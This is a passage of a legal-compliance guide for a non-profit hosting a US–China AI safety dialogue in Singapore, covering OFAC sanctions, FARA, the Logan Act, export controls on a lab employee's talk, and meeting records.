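OFAC sanctioned the retired scientist over Hong Kong and has since moved him to its menu-based list. The non-profit's software checks only the SDN List, so it misses him. A volunteer finds him with OFAC's search tool.

The non-profit does not have time to get a licence. UC San Diego's *Overview of Selected U.S. Sanctions on Iran* tells staff that OFAC may take up to a year to process one. The non-profit can turn the scientist away or rely on OFAC's 2024 letter about the Beirut meetings, which allowed listed speakers if the organiser gave them nothing of value and no specialised training.

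If he comes, he should book and pay for his own flight and room. He should not use the group's discounted hotel rate, since the discount might count as something of value. He also has to buy his own lunch, although the non-profit provides lunch for everyone else. A microphone and an interpreter are probably fine, because the letter also allowed whatever a speaker ordinarily needs to take part.

Hogan Lovells' *OFAC takes the position that certain kinds of SDN participation in public* warns that the letter settled one lawsuit and "may have limited applicability" elsewhere. OFAC's *FAQ 1190* states more broadly that Americans do not violate sanctions by engaging in constitutionally protected activity. That is of limited use to the non-profit, which still needs to know which activities the Constitution protects.

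There is also a practical worry that the scientist might be there to gather intelligence. Devex's *Do US counterterrorism laws undermine peacebuilding?* quotes Andresen, a critic of OFAC's former position, who takes this worry seriously but thinks including listed speakers in political dialogue is still the "right tradeoff". That tradeoff is easier to accept for a political discussion than for a session on how an AI lab tests its models.

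A cautious non-profit would let the scientist speak in the policy discussion and ask him to skip the technical session. This may embarrass the scholar who proposed him. Closing the guest list a month early would avoid the problem, but it would exclude people who cannot confirm until late, possibly including the official.

### Money and travel

The chair's London institute offers to pay half the cost. Foreign money alone does not require anyone to register under FARA. ICNL describes a March 2024 Justice Department opinion that excused an American non-profit from registering even though it had a grant from a foreign non-profit. The department relied on three facts: the work furthered the American group's own aims, the foreign funder did not significantly influence the work, and no foreign government directed the work or saw it directly promote that government's interests.

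Seven months later, the department told another non-profit to register over a conference whose agenda it was planning with a foreign research institute. The two opinions are hard to reconcile, but the funder's control seems to matter more than its money.

The non-profit can therefore take the London grant if the institute has no say over the guests, the agenda or what the Americans do afterwards. This means the chair, whose institute is paying half the bill, may run the discussion but not choose its subjects. ICNL also suggests keeping foreign money for overseas work separate. The London grant could pay for the room in Singapore, and American money could pay for the Americans' flights and any later briefing in Washington.

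Having everyone pay their own way would be simpler, but it favours people with rich employers. A junior researcher who knows more about incident reports than anyone else invited might have to stay at home. The Chinese ministry might also pay for its official, which would make it harder to claim that he came in a personal capacity.

A lawyer should read the grant agreement before anyone signs it. *The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) for Nonprofits / Tax-Exempts* (Sanderson, 2026) lists situations in which a non-profit should consult a lawyer. ICNL also advises consulting one, but counts the delay among FARA's burdens because organisations may put off working on an issue until a lawyer has reviewed it. The professor can consult her university's lawyers for free, but they represent the university and may prefer that she not go.

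Lawyers also sometimes treat the Logan Act as a compliance question. Law360's *Are Private Sector WTO Litigators At Risk Under Logan Act?* (2017) raised it for private lawyers in World Trade Organization cases. But no court has ruled on what a dialogue participant may do.

### The agenda

Guest and Williams recommend topics for US–China dialogues that are unlikely to spread dangerous know-how or reveal what either country's AI can do. These topics include lessons from outside audits of AI models, "red lines" that developers should not cross, and the international agreements that governments may need.

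This is sensible advice about leaks, but some of these topics carry more risk under the Logan Act. A debate about what governments should agree to is close to diplomacy, even though it gives away no technology. Sharing a lab's unpublished testing method might require an export licence, but the method has little to do with any dispute between governments. An organiser who replaces engineering topics with policy topics to satisfy an export lawyer may therefore increase the professor's risk under the Logan Act.

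For this meeting, the safest subject is how companies have investigated incidents that are already public. The riskiest subject is what deadline Beijing should accept, and several guests are flying to Singapore to discuss it.

The non-profit could send the State Department the agenda and guest list a month ahead. This notice could help the professor's defence, though it is not the same as permission. If the department gives permission, the professor would not be committing an offence, which also protects the lab employee and the chair from a charge of helping her.

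But the department might object, which would leave the professor worse off than if she had heard nothing, because she could no longer argue that officials knew about the meeting and accepted it. Or an official might ask the non-profit to drop one topic and add another. If the non-profit agrees, it will be harder to tell the Chinese guests that the meeting is independent.

The Chinese guests should also know that the State Department has their names. They may say less as a result, but they would have good reason to be angry if they found out later.

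The invitation should state that nobody at the meeting speaks for a government, and the chair should repeat this at the start. This takes almost no effort and is legally consistent with notifying officials. However, the ministry in Beijing may not believe the disclaimer.

### The technical session

On the second morning, the lab employee plans to explain how his company tests whether a model can evade human oversight. His green card lets him see most of what his American colleagues can, but it does not entitle him to share that information in Singapore.

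His employer's export lawyers tell him to use only published material. UC San Diego has a slightly looser rule for Iranian students and employees in the United States on valid visas, who may receive software or data if the export office confirms that it is publicly available or EAR99. EAR99 is the label for items that the export regulations cover but the control list does not name. An EAR99 label would not be enough for the Chinese scholar if the Entity List rules apply to her company in January, because those rules can cover EAR99 technology too.

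Sharing work labelled "safety" can still carry risks. Guest and Williams give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. This makes models easier to control, but also more useful for whatever their owners want to do. Guest and Williams see less danger in sharing methods for detecting anomalous behaviour or for keeping AI systems safe when they interact. They also favour sharing technical details of tests for whether models evade oversight, so the lab employee has chosen a good subject, but this recommendation does not replace an export review.

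The difficulty arises during questions, when the scholar asks why the test missed a failure that the company has since made public. A truthful answer would require unpublished information. If the lab employee says, "Our next model doesn't do that," he reveals something about an unreleased product. Guest and Williams also mention that people might disclose things on purpose to build trust. The chair can make it less awkward to refuse to answer by announcing beforehand that speakers will not discuss unpublished systems.

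This precaution makes the talk less timely as well as less candid. If the lawyers need three weeks to approve the slides, the talk cannot cover an incident from the week before.

The retired scientist should skip this session because a detailed lesson could count as the specialised training that OFAC's letter excluded, even though the slides are public.

### The joint statement

On the last afternoon, the group drafts a statement urging both governments to report serious AI incidents within 24 hours. Publishing the statement is public advocacy, which OLC does not think the Logan Act covers. Drafting it is riskier for the professor. If the Chinese official says he could accept 72 hours and she offers 48, they are bargaining over a subject that their governments are also negotiating. Putting the final text on a website does not turn that exchange into public advocacy.

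The official should therefore leave before the drafting starts and should not sign the statement. The scientist should leave too, since writing a document with him goes beyond hosting him as a speaker. The remaining participants can publish the statement under their own names, say that they speak only for themselves, and avoid sending it to a ministry for comment.

The result may be less useful, because a text written by four private people without the official's help does not give the Americans any idea of what his ministry might accept. The group might also choose vaguer language, such as "promptly" instead of "within 24 hours". That lowers the legal risk but leaves out the detail that negotiators have not settled.

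After the meeting, the scholar may send her ministry's edits to the statement. If the ministry asks the non-profit to publish its wording in the United States and the non-profit agrees, the non-profit may have to register under FARA. ICNL notes that a registered agent must state conspicuously on the material on whose behalf it is distributing it. Readers might then doubt that the statement came from independent experts.

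### A message for Washington

At the airport, the official asks the professor to tell a Senate staffer that his ministry would accept 48 hours. She should decline and suggest that he send the message through his embassy, though she may give the staffer her own opinion.

The professor has stayed clear of FARA and section 951 so far because the meeting was in Singapore, but both laws become a risk when she returns home. *FARA and the Upcoming NATO Summit in Washington, DC* (Jacobs and McCoy, 2024) called that summit a "potential minefield" for lobbyists and non-profits.

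If she delivers the message, she should be careful about what she tells the official afterward. ICNL points out that FARA's definition of a political consultant includes someone who informs a foreign principal about US policy. If she is acting as the official's agent, an email from California telling him how the staffer reacted could therefore be a second activity covered by FARA. The email might also count as carrying on correspondence under the Logan Act.

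She could register for $305, plus another $305 for the supplement due every six months. She would also have to describe her work and her foreign principal in a public filing and keep records that the Justice Department can audit, which would be a greater burden than the fees. Registering would protect her from a charge of failing to register, but it would end the confidentiality that made the official willing to talk. According to ICNL, it could also help prosecutors show in a later case that she knew the law.

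Lawyers differ on the current risk. Saul Ewing's *2025 FARA Report* (2026) says that enforcement in 2025 seemed to return to its pre-2016 dormancy, while Sanderson calls FARA "currently an enforcement priority". Both can be partly right, because people other than prosecutors also use the law. ICNL reports that congressional committees and state attorneys general have been pursuing non-profits over alleged violations.

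The professor is more likely to get a letter of inquiry than an indictment. The Justice Department can ask a court to order her to register only while the work continues, so it could not seek an order over a single errand she had already finished. It could still bring criminal charges within five years if it thought she had broken the law wilfully.

### The debrief

Two weeks later, the professor and the non-profit's director meet State Department officials. By then, the officials can no longer authorise anything she said in Singapore. She should tell them about the foreign official's request and that she declined it. If anything else she said worries her, she should talk to her own lawyer before the meeting.

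Under the Chatham House Rule, the Americans may report what they heard without naming the speaker, but there were only three Chinese guests. If the professor says that "a Chinese participant who advises a ministry" expects a concession, she has identified the scholar. The remark could reach American intelligence agencies, and if Chinese officials later learned of it, the scholar might face questions under China's secrecy laws. The chair should have told everyone on the first morning that the Americans would brief their government, even though some guests would then have spoken less freely.

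Records create a similar conflict. ICNL advises non-profits to document the facts behind any FARA exemption they claim, and suggests that those at higher risk adopt a policy on which documents to keep. Full notes could show that the professor made no offer to the official, but they would also show what the scholar said, and an investigator could subpoena them.

A reasonable compromise is to keep the email to the State Department, the agenda, the opening disclaimer, the receipts and each American's notes of their own remarks, but no transcript. The non-profit should decide this before the meeting, because destroying notes after the Justice Department sends a letter could be a more serious crime than anything that happened in Singapore.
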